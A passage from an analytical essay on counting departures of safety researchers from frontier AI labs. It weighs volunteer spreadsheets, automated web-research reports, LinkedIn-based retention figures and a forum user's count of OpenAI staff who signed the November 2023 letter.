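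A volunteer spreadsheet of all OpenAI departures included people whom OpenAI had never employed. Some ChatGPT users who had made customised versions of the chatbot, which OpenAI calls GPTs, described themselves online as working at OpenAI, and a number of them ended up in the spreadsheet. It probably also missed some real departures.

In 2024, a forum user used the spreadsheet to compare departures among people who had and had not signed the November 2023 staff letter. The user tried to clean up the list by checking each name missing from the letter but, at least at first, accepted the names that were on it. A signature is good evidence that someone worked at OpenAI but doesn't show that they later left, so some signers could still have been wrongly counted as departures.

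Missing names and wrongly included names can offset each other in a list's total. Suppose 40 people have left a company, and a spreadsheet lists 30 of them plus 15 people who never worked there. Its total of 45 is close to the true number, but a third of its names are wrong and it omits a quarter of the real departures. A count of departing safety staff based on this spreadsheet could be far off.

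If two people compile lists separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many exits both missed. The estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of names they share. If lists of 12 and 10 names share eight, the estimated total is 15. Together the lists contain 14 different names, so about one exit is missing from both.

Estimating the total number of departures from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. People who compile lists of AI departures read the same articles and the same posts on X, and they all miss departures that nobody publicizes. The true total is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

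As of October 2026, nobody appears to maintain a public tracker of safety departures. The closest is *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026), an online database entry last updated on March 1, before Coxon and Robinson resigned and before OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

Even if the entry were up to date, it would be of limited use for counting departures, because it covers only senior researchers who left over worries that the labs were putting capabilities ahead of safety. El Observador's list has the same limitation, since it covers only people who left with public warnings. Neither can show what share of all safety departures were protests, because both omit safety researchers who left for other reasons, such as better pay or caring for a parent.

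### Automated censuses of researcher moves

Software can now compile lists of departures on request. Keenable, which runs an automated web research tool, produced at least five reports in August 2026 on researchers who had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. The reports covered much the same question, but their totals differed widely. One, *The talent war runs one way* (2026), found 14 moves up to August 27, while another, *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026), found 51 up to the same day.

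The other three totals lie in between. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) lists 21 moves, Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) lists 27, and Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026) lists 38.

| Report and last date covered | Moves found | From OpenAI to Meta | Scope |
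|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, August 27 | 14 | 2 at most | Direct moves by researchers; includes moves to Microsoft AI |
| Keenable, August 24 | 21 | 7 | Direct moves among eight labs |
| Keenable, August 28 | 27 | 12 | Researchers only; product executives and unverifiable entries removed |
| Keenable, August 20 | 38 | 14 | Researchers, research engineers and technical research leaders |
| Keenable, August 27 | 51 | 13 | As in the row above, plus technical founders |

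The totals differ partly because the reports differ in scope. For example, the report with 51 moves includes technical founders. The report with 27 began with about 82 rows from three searches, but many of those rows were duplicates.

The shortest list differs in the column for OpenAI and Meta because its search missed most of the largest group of moves in the period, not because of its scope. Meta hired heavily from its rivals in the summer of 2025, and the longest list has ten moves into Meta in June alone. The shortest list has no moves before July 2025, although its stated period begins in January. At least 12 of its 14 moves were out of Google DeepMind and a start-up called Thinking Machines Lab, so at most two could be from OpenAI to Meta.

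The tool also gave different answers to identical questions. In September it received the same request twice, word for word, for a list of researchers who had moved between frontier labs since 2025. Keenable's *Meta AI's June–July 2025 raid dominates 64 frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) covers the period to September 5 and counts 64 moves. Keenable's *OpenAI to Meta is the busiest corridor of the frontier-lab talent war* (2026) covers five more days but counts only 50. The number of moves since a fixed date cannot go down, so either one total is wrong or the tool changed what it counted. Two days before the first of these lists, an almost identical question had produced 41 moves, in Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gives way to a 2026 exodus* (2026).

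Keenable warns that its automated extraction may contain errors and that it does not verify the contents of these reports, and it describes the lists as incomplete. In the report with 50 moves, three rows have no source link. The report with 51 moves cites a cryptocurrency exchange's website for the departures from Google DeepMind in June 2026. Despite these warnings, a reader who saw only one of the reports would have no way of knowing that another, made by the same tool for the same period, had a total more than three times as large.

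None of the reports is about safety staff, and their method would undercount safety departures because it counts only people who moved directly from one frontier lab to another. It should include Scandinaro, but it would leave out anyone who, like Brundage, left a lab for independent policy research. It would also miss nearly all the people who resign in protest and join no rival.

Counting departures by destination can also record an exit late. Axios reported in June 2026 that Zoph was leaving OpenAI, while the longest of the August lists dates his next move to August.

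### Checking a list of departures

Before using any list of departures, an analyst should check four things:

- The inclusion rule should be clear enough to apply to someone who is not on the list. Faced with Hitzig, for example, a reader should be able to work out whether she belongs on a list of safety exits. If the compiler chose people because they were famous or had criticised their employer, the list cannot supply the numerator of an attrition rate.

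- Each entry needs evidence of two separate facts, that the person worked at the lab and that they have left. Job titles should come from the person or the employer, since headlines are unreliable on this point. The compiler should also check every name with the same care. Checking only the surprising ones leaves errors among the rest. Ten articles that repeat one interview count as one source.

- A departure can have several dates. Sutskever announced his exit in May 2024, but his LinkedIn page puts it in June. McGrew announced his that September and said he would stay for another two months, so a list of people who had actually left by the end of the month should not include him. The list should state which date it uses and when the compiler last updated it.

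- Someone has to record the people who stayed. Sherwood News (2024) could report that 41 of the 702 signers of OpenAI's staff letter had left by September 2024 only because the letter also named the other 661. Petitions can serve the same purpose, with some care. In 2026 Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed one asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees, according to thezvi. Those names would make a large roster with a known date, though only of people worried enough to sign. Goldman's article names ten of the people who left OpenAI and none of the 16 who remained.

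## Estimates drawn from LinkedIn profiles

Data firms that collect LinkedIn profiles can count both the people who stayed at a lab and those who left, so they can calculate attrition rates, which cannot be calculated from news lists. They also find exits that no reporter covered. By March 2026, former OpenAI staff had moved to more than 150 companies, according to *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), a summary of profile data by the careers website TalentProfile. Only four organisations had each taken more than 15 of them since 2023.

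The weakness of profile data is that people write their own profiles. A data firm has to infer who works where and who has left from these profiles, usually without seeing payroll records.

### How a profile becomes an exit

The firm collects profiles, matches each job to an employer, dates the job's start and end, and then decides who has left.

The press often repeats retention figures for AI labs from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. Its data come from a platform that it says tracks more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations, but the platform misses anyone who has no profile or has hidden it. This doesn't bias the attrition rate if those people leave as often as everyone else, but a data firm can't easily check whether they do. Suppose a lab has 200 staff, 150 of whom have visible profiles. If 15 of those 150 leave in a year, the firm will report attrition of 10%.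 If 15 of the other 50 also leave, the true figure is 15%.

Matching profiles to employers goes wrong when the employer named on a profile is not quite the organisation being measured. SignalFire left Meta AI out of its analysis because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta. Google DeepMind is easier to isolate, but people move between it and the rest of Google. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, puts internal transfers first among DeepMind's sources of recruits. A Google engineer who transfers to DeepMind can therefore show up as a new arrival. If a data firm treats the opposite move as an exit, its attrition figure for DeepMind will include people who never left Google.

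Acquisitions cause a similar problem. The same newsletter lists Statsig, a company that OpenAI bought, among the main sources of OpenAI's hires. When a lab buys a firm of 100 people, 100 new employees can appear at once. Any who change their old employer's name to the lab's on their profiles will seem to have worked at the lab for years.

False employment claims mostly make attrition look too low. The ChatGPT users who described themselves as working at OpenAI had no job there to leave, and some probably never removed the claim. If 20 of a lab's 100 staff leave, attrition is 20%, but counting 25 false profiles that never change as staff would lower the estimate to 16%. If someone does delete a false claim, it can be counted as a departure.

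SignalFire warns that some profiles have incomplete date ranges. A job listed only as "2023 to 2025" could have lasted anywhere from just over a year to almost three, so the profile doesn't show whether the person stayed for two years. The firm can exclude such people or guess the missing months, and either choice may change the result.

The last step is to decide that someone has left. The usual sign is an end date or a new employer, and both depend on the person updating the profile. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) acknowledges that employees may not have updated their profiles or announced their exits. Late updates lead to an undercount of recent exits. If exits happen evenly through the year and everyone records theirs three months late, a firm counting at the end of December will find only three-quarters of that year's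 exits. People with a new job to announce probably update soonest, so the delay may be longest for safety staff who resign without one.

Paid non-compete periods can hide an exit for even longer. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that DeepMind was reportedly barring some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, during which they did no work but received their normal salaries. A researcher who stopped work after 20 months and then spent six months under such a clause could appear to have stayed for 26 months. A two-year retention figure would count her as retained, which may be correct as a matter of employment, although she stopped working for DeepMind four months before the two-year mark.

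### Checking profiles against better records

SignalFire discloses that its data may contain errors but does not estimate how large they are. The best test would be to compare the profiles with a lab's own payroll, but no such public comparison seems to exist for a frontier lab.

Published headcounts allow a weaker test. A data firm could compare the number of people it places at Anthropic with the roughly 5,300 employees reported in the company's prospectus. But the totals can match by accident. If a lab has 1,000 staff and the firm finds 900 of them, plus 100 people who left without updating their profiles, its headcount will be right even though it has missed 100 exits.

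Official statistics are of little use for checking LinkedIn-based estimates of safety staff turnover, because they cover whole industries. A firm that compiles profile data could compare its separation rate for the technology sector with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, but close agreement across hundreds of thousands of workers would not show that the firm's data were accurate for 30 safety researchers.

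For a small group, it makes more sense to start with departures that the person or the employer has confirmed, then check how many appear in the profile data and how long they take to appear. Peter Deng would have counted as a miss in September 2024, because his LinkedIn page still listed him at OpenAI weeks after the press reported his exit. This check would probably overstate the data's accuracy, since well-known people are the easiest to track.

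### SignalFire's retention figures

SignalFire's May 2025 report gives two-year retention rates for three AI labs and for Meta, based on employees hired at least two years earlier. If staff leave at a constant rate, annual attrition is one minus the square root of the two-year retention rate.

| Employer | Two-year retention | Implied annual attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
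| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

The real rate may not have been constant. OpenAI's 67% would also result if 5% of new hires left in their first year and nearly 30% of the rest left in their second. An analyst who used 18% to predict departures in the third year could then be far off. The figures also describe fairly new employees, who may be more or less likely to leave than people who have been at a lab for five years.

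SignalFire's analysis covered 2023 and 2024. It excluded xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek because they had not operated for the whole period. The figures predate Meta's poaching in the summer of 2025 and all departures in 2026.

SignalFire does not say how many people each percentage is based on, and Anthropic was still small when it hired the people in this group. If Anthropic's 80% is based on 200 hires, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so its two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably too wide to be chance, though some of it could arise because one company's former staff update their profiles sooner than the other's.

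Nolan's June 2025 *Fortune* article on the report misdescribed Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate "for employees hired over the last two years". SignalFire's group included only people hired at least two years earlier, so they had all had two full years in which to leave. Most people hired within the last two years would have had much less time, and someone hired the previous month would almost certainly still be there.

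If a lab hires evenly over two years, has a constant attrition rate, and keeps 80% of its recruits for at least two years, about 90% of everyone hired in that period will still be there at the end of it. If only 80% of Anthropic's hires from such a period were still there, as *Fortune*'s wording implies, its annual attrition would be about 21%. That is roughly double the 10.6% implied by SignalFire's definition, and slightly above Meta's rate.

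SignalFire's explanations deserve more caution than its numbers. The firm manages about $3 billion, invests in young AI companies and uses the same data platform to help them recruit, so the report also advertises its services. None of the notable investments it lists is a frontier lab, but its account of why people stay at Anthropic still reads rather like recruitment material. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, including researcher autonomy, flexible work and an absence of "title politics", without testing this against more ordinary explanations, such as the rising value of employees' shares.

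The report also claims that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and gives a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 for DeepMind. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they depend on the size of the labs. Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers, another has 300, and each loses 1% of its engineers to the other. Thirty people leave the larger lab and three leave the smaller one, a ratio of ten to one, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledges part of this, noting that DeepMind's team was larger and that one would expect some movement towards a fashionable start-up.

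SignalFire (2026) published a new edition in June but did not update the retention figures for individual labs. The Pragmatic Engineer was still using the old figures in 2026 to call Anthropic's retention the highest of all AI labs.

The new edition of SignalFire's report puts attrition at about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies, compared with about 13% for sales and design staff. It does not define attrition or state the period these rates cover. Meta is one of the 12, and 9% is less than half the annual rate for Meta in the table above. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers everyone Meta had hired fairly recently, while the later one covers only engineers and presumably includes long-serving ones.

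### Why a hiring ratio is not an exit rate

Zeki Data, a British data firm, compares hires with exits. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the firm's findings in August 2026. They cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki relies on public information, so it may have undercounted these people.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Slower hiring alone could cause a drop as large as DeepMind's, so the drop doesn't show that its staff became six times as likely to leave.

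If a lab of 100 people loses ten in a year, it must hire 110 to double in size, a ratio of 11 hires to each departure. To grow by a tenth, it needs only 20 hires, and the ratio is 2, even though the same number of people left. DeepMind's ratio fell by about as much as in this example, so slower growth could account for nearly all of the change. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, SignalFire similarly cautioned against expecting established companies such as Meta and Google to expand as fast as young ones.

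To get from the ratio to an exit rate, an analyst also needs to know how fast the lab grew. Every hire either replaces a leaver or adds to headcount, so

exits = net growth in headcount ÷ (ratio − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering headcount at about 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. If OpenAI began 2025 with 100 research and engineering staff and grew to 197, its ratio of 5.7 hires per exit implies about 21 exits, or 14% of average headcount. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. These estimates are loose because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. They suggest that Anthropic's faster growth explains only a little of the gap between the two labs' ratios. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic while still losing 14% a year, its ratio would have been about 7, compared with Anthropic's 22.

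The calculation doesn't work for DeepMind because Zeki's ratios for it cover single quarters more than three years apart. With average growth of 27% a year, the 2023 ratio implies annual attrition of about 2% and the 2026 ratio about 24%. DeepMind may not have grown at 27% in either period, so neither result is reliable. Zeki also compiled its data in August, before the third quarter of 2026 ended and before some of that quarter's leavers would have updated their profiles.

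Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months specialised in large language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but whether it was one depends on how many people joined and left. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 leavers. It would have gained specialists overall at any ratio of joiners to leavers above roughly 1.2, even if they became a smaller share of its staff.

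The article's most useful attrition figure is that 13 (45%) of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. Nolan calls these losses heavy, but the paper came out in July 2021, so the annual attrition rate is about 11%. That is close to the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind and far below the rate of about 30% a year for the people who wrote four early OpenAI papers.

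### What average tenure measures

The average tenure of OpenAI's US staff is about 16 months, according to a March 2026 *Business Insider* analysis, as reported by TalentProfile. The analysis used data from Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks employment histories. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, which summarises the same analysis, notes that OpenAI had grown from around 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 since the launch of ChatGPT. Growth alone lowers average tenure, though TalentProfile calls the figure a sign of "a transient workforce".

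A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose headcount grows at a steady continuous rate *r*, and exits per person employed run at a steady rate *d* a year. A firm that was smaller *t* years ago hired proportionally fewer people then, which reduces the number with *t* years of tenure by a factor of e^(−*rt*). Exits since then reduce it by a further factor of e^(−*dt*). The number of current staff with tenure *t* is therefore proportional to e^(−(*r* + *d*)*t*), and the mean of that distribution is

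mean tenure = 1 ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Growth and exits have the same effect in this formula, so nobody can tell from mean tenure alone which is high. The table gives the mean tenure in months for different combinations of the two.

| Headcount growth | Exits of 10% a year | Exits of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 |
| 10% a year | 61 | 41 |
| Doubles every year (*r* = 0.69) | 15 | 13 |

Doubling the attrition rate halves average tenure at a firm of constant size, but shortens it by less than two months at a firm that doubles in size every year.

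OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,500 according to a March 2026 version of Palazzolo's organisation chart. Steady growth between those two points gives an *r* of about 0.76 a year. With no exits, the formula gives a mean tenure of just under 16 months. The close match is partly luck, since OpenAI's growth was not perfectly steady and some people certainly left. Still, one would expect an average of about 16 months from the hiring alone, so it is not evidence of high attrition.

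It is also unclear which employees the average tenure covers. Yu attributes the headcount figures in *Careers at OpenAI* to Live Data, which tracked 1,300 LinkedIn profiles between January 2023 and March 2026. If the tenure figure is based on the same profiles, it covers less than a third of OpenAI's staff, and an even smaller share if some of the 1,300 had already left.

The 16-month figure for OpenAI might measure how long current employees have worked there so far or how long former employees stayed. Pin's *Employee Tenure by Funding Stage* (2026), which covers more than three million completed jobs, reports a median tenure of 12 to 16 months, depending on the company's funding stage when the person joined. If OpenAI's figure were also a median for completed jobs, it would look quite ordinary by comparison.

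Counting only finished jobs leaves out everyone who is still employed. At a young company it also favors short stays, since no finished stay at a three-year-old company can be longer than three years. People who change jobs often are overrepresented, because someone who moves every year contributes ten stays in a decade and someone who never moves contributes none. The type of average also matters. For people who joined companies at Series A, an early funding round, Pin's median is 16 months but its mean is 21.

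TalentProfile reports that OpenAI has added four times as many engineers as it has lost since 2023, which is a better clue to its attrition. If that means four hires for each exit, and the number of engineers quadrupled along with total headcount over a little more than three years, about 14% of engineers left each year. That matches the estimate from Zeki's figures, which is mildly reassuring, but both firms rely on public employment data and could share the same errors.

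### Finding safety staff in the data

None of these figures measures attrition among safety staff. SignalFire's retention figures cover all of a company's employees. Its 2026 edition breaks down the staff of six AI labs by function, with 9.2% in human resources and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal work, but gives no figure for safety.

Zeki's data are closer to what an analyst needs, because they cover only researchers and engineers. But one of the job titles they include, member of technical staff, doesn't indicate what a person works on. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so it would probably miss the heads of safety teams, whose exits attract the most attention. It sorts people by expertise in areas such as robotics and computer vision, and could presumably do the same for safety, but Nolan reports no figure for safety staff.

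Profiles may not show when someone moves out of safety work inside a lab either. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors in the year to July 2026, some to work on its Gemini models. Those who stayed at DeepMind could have left their profiles unchanged, and so could a safety researcher whom a lab moved to product work.

Company-wide attrition rates cannot substitute for rates specific to safety staff. If safety staff are 4% of a lab, as Kolter's count implied for OpenAI, and their attrition doubles from 10% to 20% while everyone else's stays at 10%, the company-wide rate rises to only 10.4%.

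## What happened to OpenAI's November 2023 staff over the next year

Comparing turnover among safety staff with turnover among their colleagues requires a roster of the whole company, and OpenAI seems to be the only frontier lab for which outsiders have had anything close to one. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the employees signed a letter demanding his return, and copies of the letter leaked with the signers' names. Over the following year, a forum user and a data firm separately checked who had left.

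They found low attrition across the company, but the forum user found that about half the members of two teams working on AI's long-term risks had left a year later, compared with about a tenth of everyone else. This is the best public comparison between safety staff and their colleagues, though it has several weaknesses.

### A roster from a leaked letter

The signers wanted the directors to resign and bring Altman back. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quotes their warning that they otherwise "may choose to resign from OpenAI". The first leaked copy of their letter had 505 names, and later copies had 667 and then 702. Press reports put the company's headcount at 770, including one by PYMNTS when just over 500 people had signed.

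The leaked copies of the letter together name 702 of OpenAI's 770 employees, which leaves 68 who are on none of them. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have a list of those 68, so an outsider can identify one only by finding someone who worked there in November 2023 and whose name is missing from the letter.

"Unlisted" is a more accurate word for these 68 people than "non-signers", because many of them signed later. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 people had signed by the end of Monday, November 20. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* puts the number at just over 737, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gives at least 725. If either of the two higher figures is right, only 23 to 33 people never signed.

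### Counting the exits by hand

A user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, made the count under the name orthonormal. It was meant to settle a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The question was how many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505 signers of the letter would still work at the company a year later. It covered 265 people: the 197 who appear only on later copies of the letter and the 68 who are not listed.

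To find exits, orthonormal started with the volunteer spreadsheet of OpenAI departures, which contained many false entries, and planned to check its names against other sources. The count excluded contractors because orthonormal understood that the figure of 770 covered only full-time employees and that only they could sign. It included recruiters, marketers and finance staff, since people in those jobs had signed too. The roster excluded anyone hired after the letter.

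The author published results at least three times before the year was up.

| Group | First count, spring 2024 | After Kokotajlo's interview, August | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 505 signers | 13 (2.6%) | not given | 24 (4.8%) |
| Next 197 signers | 10 (5.1%) | 13 (6.6%) | 13 (6.6%) |
| Unlisted 68 | 7 (10.3%) | 11 (16%) | 19 (27.9%) |

The September update followed the exits of Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, which all became public on the same Wednesday (Fortune, 2024). All three were among the first 505 signers. The author had verified 56 departures in total, or 7.3% of 770, and described every figure as a lower bound because some exits were probably missing.

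Some of the increase came from finding earlier departures, so the rows do not show how fast people were leaving. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, left in April, according to Sherwood News, but was not counted until September. The September update also added a research engineer who had left in March.

The search was also better at finding safety staff than other employees. In an August interview, Daniel Kokotajlo named seven safety researchers whom the author had missed. Four of them were among the unlisted 68, which raised that group's exits from seven to 11. No former employee seems to have done the same for a department such as recruiting or accounting. If the count missed more exits among ordinary staff than among safety staff, it overstated the gap between the two groups.

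### Who the leavers were

The September update identifies 19 leavers who belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it. They account for a third of all the exits.

| Group | All exits | Superalignment and close colleagues | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 505 signers | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Next 197 signers | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Unlisted 68 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 56 | 19 | 37 |

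Without those 19 people, the difference between early and later signers nearly disappears. Twenty of the remaining 501 early signers (4.0%) had left, compared with nine of the remaining 193 later signers (4.7%). The rate among unlisted staff falls by half, from 27.9% to 14.0%, but is still about three times the rate among signers.

These adjusted rates are a little too low. They exclude the safety staff who left, but the denominators still include those who stayed, because the update lists only people who left. This especially affects the unlisted group, which probably contained many Superalignment members who were still at OpenAI.

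Other evidence also suggests that safety researchers were less likely to be on the letter. A forum user checked the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on using language models to explain the inner workings of other language models. Nine still worked at the company in November 2023, but only five of them were on a copy of the letter that had about 90% of all staff. Nine people is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the large number of Superalignment names among the unlisted leavers.

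### A second count of the same names

Sherwood News asked Live Data Technologies, the employment-data firm, to look up all 702 signers. The firm found that 41 of them, or 5.8%, had changed employers by September 2024. The hand count had found 37 exits, or 5.3%, among the same people.

The two counts agree closely, so it is unlikely that either missed most of the signers who left. They also had different weaknesses, since Live Data searched for every name in the same way, while orthonormal relied on a spreadsheet, news and tips. If orthonormal's count had missed a large share of the exits among ordinary staff, Live Data should have found far more than 41.

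The two lists have similar totals but may contain different people. Sherwood News names only a few of the 41, so nobody can check the overlap. If the lists shared 30 names and had no errors, 48 different signers would have left, or 6.8%. Even if they shared no names, the total would be 78, or 11.1%, still well below the rate for the unlisted staff.

The counts may also treat recent exits differently. Live Data looked for people who had changed employers, so it could have missed someone who resigned without taking another job. orthonormal included Murati, McGrew and Zoph, who had announced their exits only days before Sherwood News published its article. Both counts could also have missed the same quiet exits.

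The larger problem is that Live Data checked only people who were on the letter. Sherwood News called the overall turnover "shockingly low", which is fair for the signers. Adding all 19 known leavers who were not on the letter to Live Data's 41 raises company-wide attrition only to 7.8%. But the firm's count could not have included 11 of the 19 known leavers connected with Superalignment, because they were not on the letter.

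Live Data's result therefore supports the low rate among signers but doesn't confirm the high rate among the unlisted 68, which is based only on the hand count.

### The position after a year

The Manifold question was about who was still at OpenAI on November 22, 2024. In a later update, its author estimated that 81% of the 265 people were still there, but had incomplete or missing information on 73 of the company's 770 employees. The lowest possible figure was 69% and the highest was 84%. These figures were provisional because the author wanted more help tracing people before settling the market.

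The two limits are missing-status bounds, which show how much the result could change if the author traced everyone. The update does not give the counts behind its percentages, but the percentages imply that about 183 of the 265 people were confirmed as still employed, about 42 were confirmed as gone, and about 40 had unknown status.

| Treatment of the 40 unknowns | Calculation | Retained |
|---|---|---|
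| Leave them out | 183 ÷ 225 | 81% |
| Count them all as gone | 183 ÷ 265 | 69% |
| Count them all as still employed | 223 ÷ 265 | 84% |

The 81% is much closer to the upper bound because most people whose status is known had stayed. Assuming that everyone of unknown status had stayed raises the result by only three points, while assuming that they had all left lowers it by 12.

Under the market's rules, the author had to leave out the unknowns, which amounts to assuming that they left at the same rate as everyone else. There is no strong reason to believe this, since a person with no online profile may have stayed at OpenAI all year or moved to a small company without telling anyone. The 81% was also barely above the cutoff for the market's top answer, "at least 80%". Finding about four more leavers among the 40 unknowns, and no more stayers, would have pushed it below 80%.

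The bounds also explain why attrition in this group seemed to jump after September. The September count had 32 exits among the 265 staff, or 12%, but it treated everyone without a confirmed exit as still employed. On the same basis, the 42 exits in the later count come to 16%. The other three points of the increase to 19% come from excluding people whose status was unknown from the denominator.

If about 40 of the 73 unknowns were among the 265, about 33 were among the first 505 signers. That would mean information was missing for 15% of the slower group and 7% of the early signers. The gap is unsurprising, because the author had the names of everyone on the letter but had to find the unlisted staff one at a time.

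The count of unknowns may be up to 20 too high, because OpenAI may have had 750 employees in November 2023 rather than 770. In that case, only 48 people were unlisted, and removing all 20 unknowns would narrow the bounds to 75% and 83%.

The betting odds are much less useful than the count. When trading closed, they implied only a 52% chance that at least 80% of the 265 had stayed, and a 28% chance that 60% to 80% had. But the author had already written in September that the top answer looked likely, and the odds contain no employment records.

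### Safety teams and everyone else

The most important result in the later update is the difference in retention between teams. The author named Superalignment and Policy Research as the two teams most concerned with catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence. By the time of the update, neither team existed, and only about half of their November 2023 members were still at OpenAI, compared with about 90% of everyone else.

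Unlike Kokotajlo's estimate, this result is measured from a fixed date and counts people who moved to another team as retained. It also has a comparison group from the same company over the same period.

The missing information is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose the two safety teams had 40 members and all 73 people whose status is unknown were among the other 730 employees. If 90% of the remaining 657 stayed, that is 591 people. Even if all 73 unknowns left, retention among the 730 would be 81%, far above the safety teams' 50%.

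The update does not give the number of people on the two teams, so any figure is a guess. The September list names 19 leavers connected with Superalignment alone. If those 19 were about half of the staff in question, there were roughly 40 to begin with, but some of the 19 were close colleagues rather than members. A later section tests whether a gap this large could arise by chance, which depends on the size of the teams.

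The author could have inflated the rate by deciding who belonged to the teams after learning who had left. The September list includes policy staff who "seem to have been closely connected" with Superalignment, as well as John Schulman, a borderline case. The later update may have used proper membership lists but does not include them.

### Signing late was not the cause

The author originally thought OpenAI's leaders might treat the speed of signing as a test of personal loyalty, making slow signers more likely to leave or be pushed out. The early counts seemed to support this, since attrition was higher among the next 197 signers than among the first 505, and highest among the 68 staff who weren't listed.

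The later update excluded the two safety teams to test whether the speed of signing predicted who left. Among people on other teams who signed after the first leak but before the last, retention was again about 90%. The author concluded that the hypothesis was wrong, noting that Policy Research had signed as quickly as anyone. A person's team predicted whether they left, and speed had seemed to matter mainly because Superalignment members signed slowly or not at all.

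This answers the question about slow signers but not the one about people missing from the letter. By September, eight unlisted people outside the Superalignment group had left, at least 14% of such staff, and the update gives no separate one-year figure for them. Eight is too few to support much of a conclusion, and one of the eight worked on policy, but it remains possible that staff who did not sign were more likely to leave whatever their job.

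Instead of the loyalty test, the author proposed that OpenAI got rid of two teams that were inconvenient for its priorities. The author had also heard privately that OpenAI began withholding some important resources from Superalignment soon after Altman returned. Neither claim follows from the retention figures. A team could lose half its members because managers wanted them out, because its leaders left and others followed, or because rivals were hiring in its field.

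### Weak points in the roster

Nearly every figure for the unlisted group depends on the headcount of 770, which came from press reports. Some of them called it approximate, and orthonormal looked for independent confirmation but found none. Subtraction leaves only 68 unlisted people, so a small error in the headcount would change their rate a lot. With 750 employees, the September rate for unlisted staff would be 19 in 48, or 40%. With 790, it would be 19 in 88, or 22%. Both are several times the rate for signers, so it is fairly certain that the unlisted rate was higher, although the exact figure of 27.9% is unreliable.

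The comparison between the safety teams and everyone else depends much less on the headcount. Counting twenty more or fewer employees would hardly change a retention rate for more than 700 people, and it would not change the safety teams' rate at all if their members were correctly identified.

The leaked copies are also poor evidence of when someone decided to sign. One forum user had heard that the online document kept crashing and that adding names was slow. The published copies did lag behind the real total. Silicon Republic (2023) described one with 599 signatures when about 700 people had signed. A commenter on the Manifold question added that some employees probably didn't sign at once only because it was late at night. Such errors put people in the wrong group more or less at random, which would tend to hide a real effect of signing speed, so they slightly weaken the author's case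 for rejecting the loyalty hypothesis.

We also can't tell from a missing signature what someone thought of the board's decision. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, did not sign, but he separately called on the board to resign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner also agreed that the directors should go, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He said that there was pressure to sign, so some signers may not have fully agreed with the letter. Sutskever signed although he had voted to dismiss Altman.

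This matters mainly if an analyst uses the letter to sort employees into Altman's supporters and opponents, rather than only as a list of employees. The leaked copies don't contain enough information to calculate an attrition rate for people who refused to sign. If all 19 unlisted leavers refused, the rate would be 58% with 33 non-signers, or 83% with 23. It could be much lower if some of the 19 signed after the last leak.

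Another forum user thought that two of the 19 unlisted leavers had not been full-time employees. The author replied that one had described himself as a technical program manager since September 2023 and the other as a research engineer from April 2023, and asked why either should be excluded. Removing both would lower the rate from 27.9% to 25%. The denominator would stay the same, because the 770 would not have included contractors.

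The author also expected many people to leave, which might lead someone to search harder for exits among slow signers or accept weaker evidence of them. However, the author admitted to having been too pessimistic about overall attrition and published the result that contradicted the loyalty hypothesis. Live Data, which had no obvious stake in the question, found slightly more exits among the signers than orthonormal did. No such check exists for the unlisted staff or the two safety teams.

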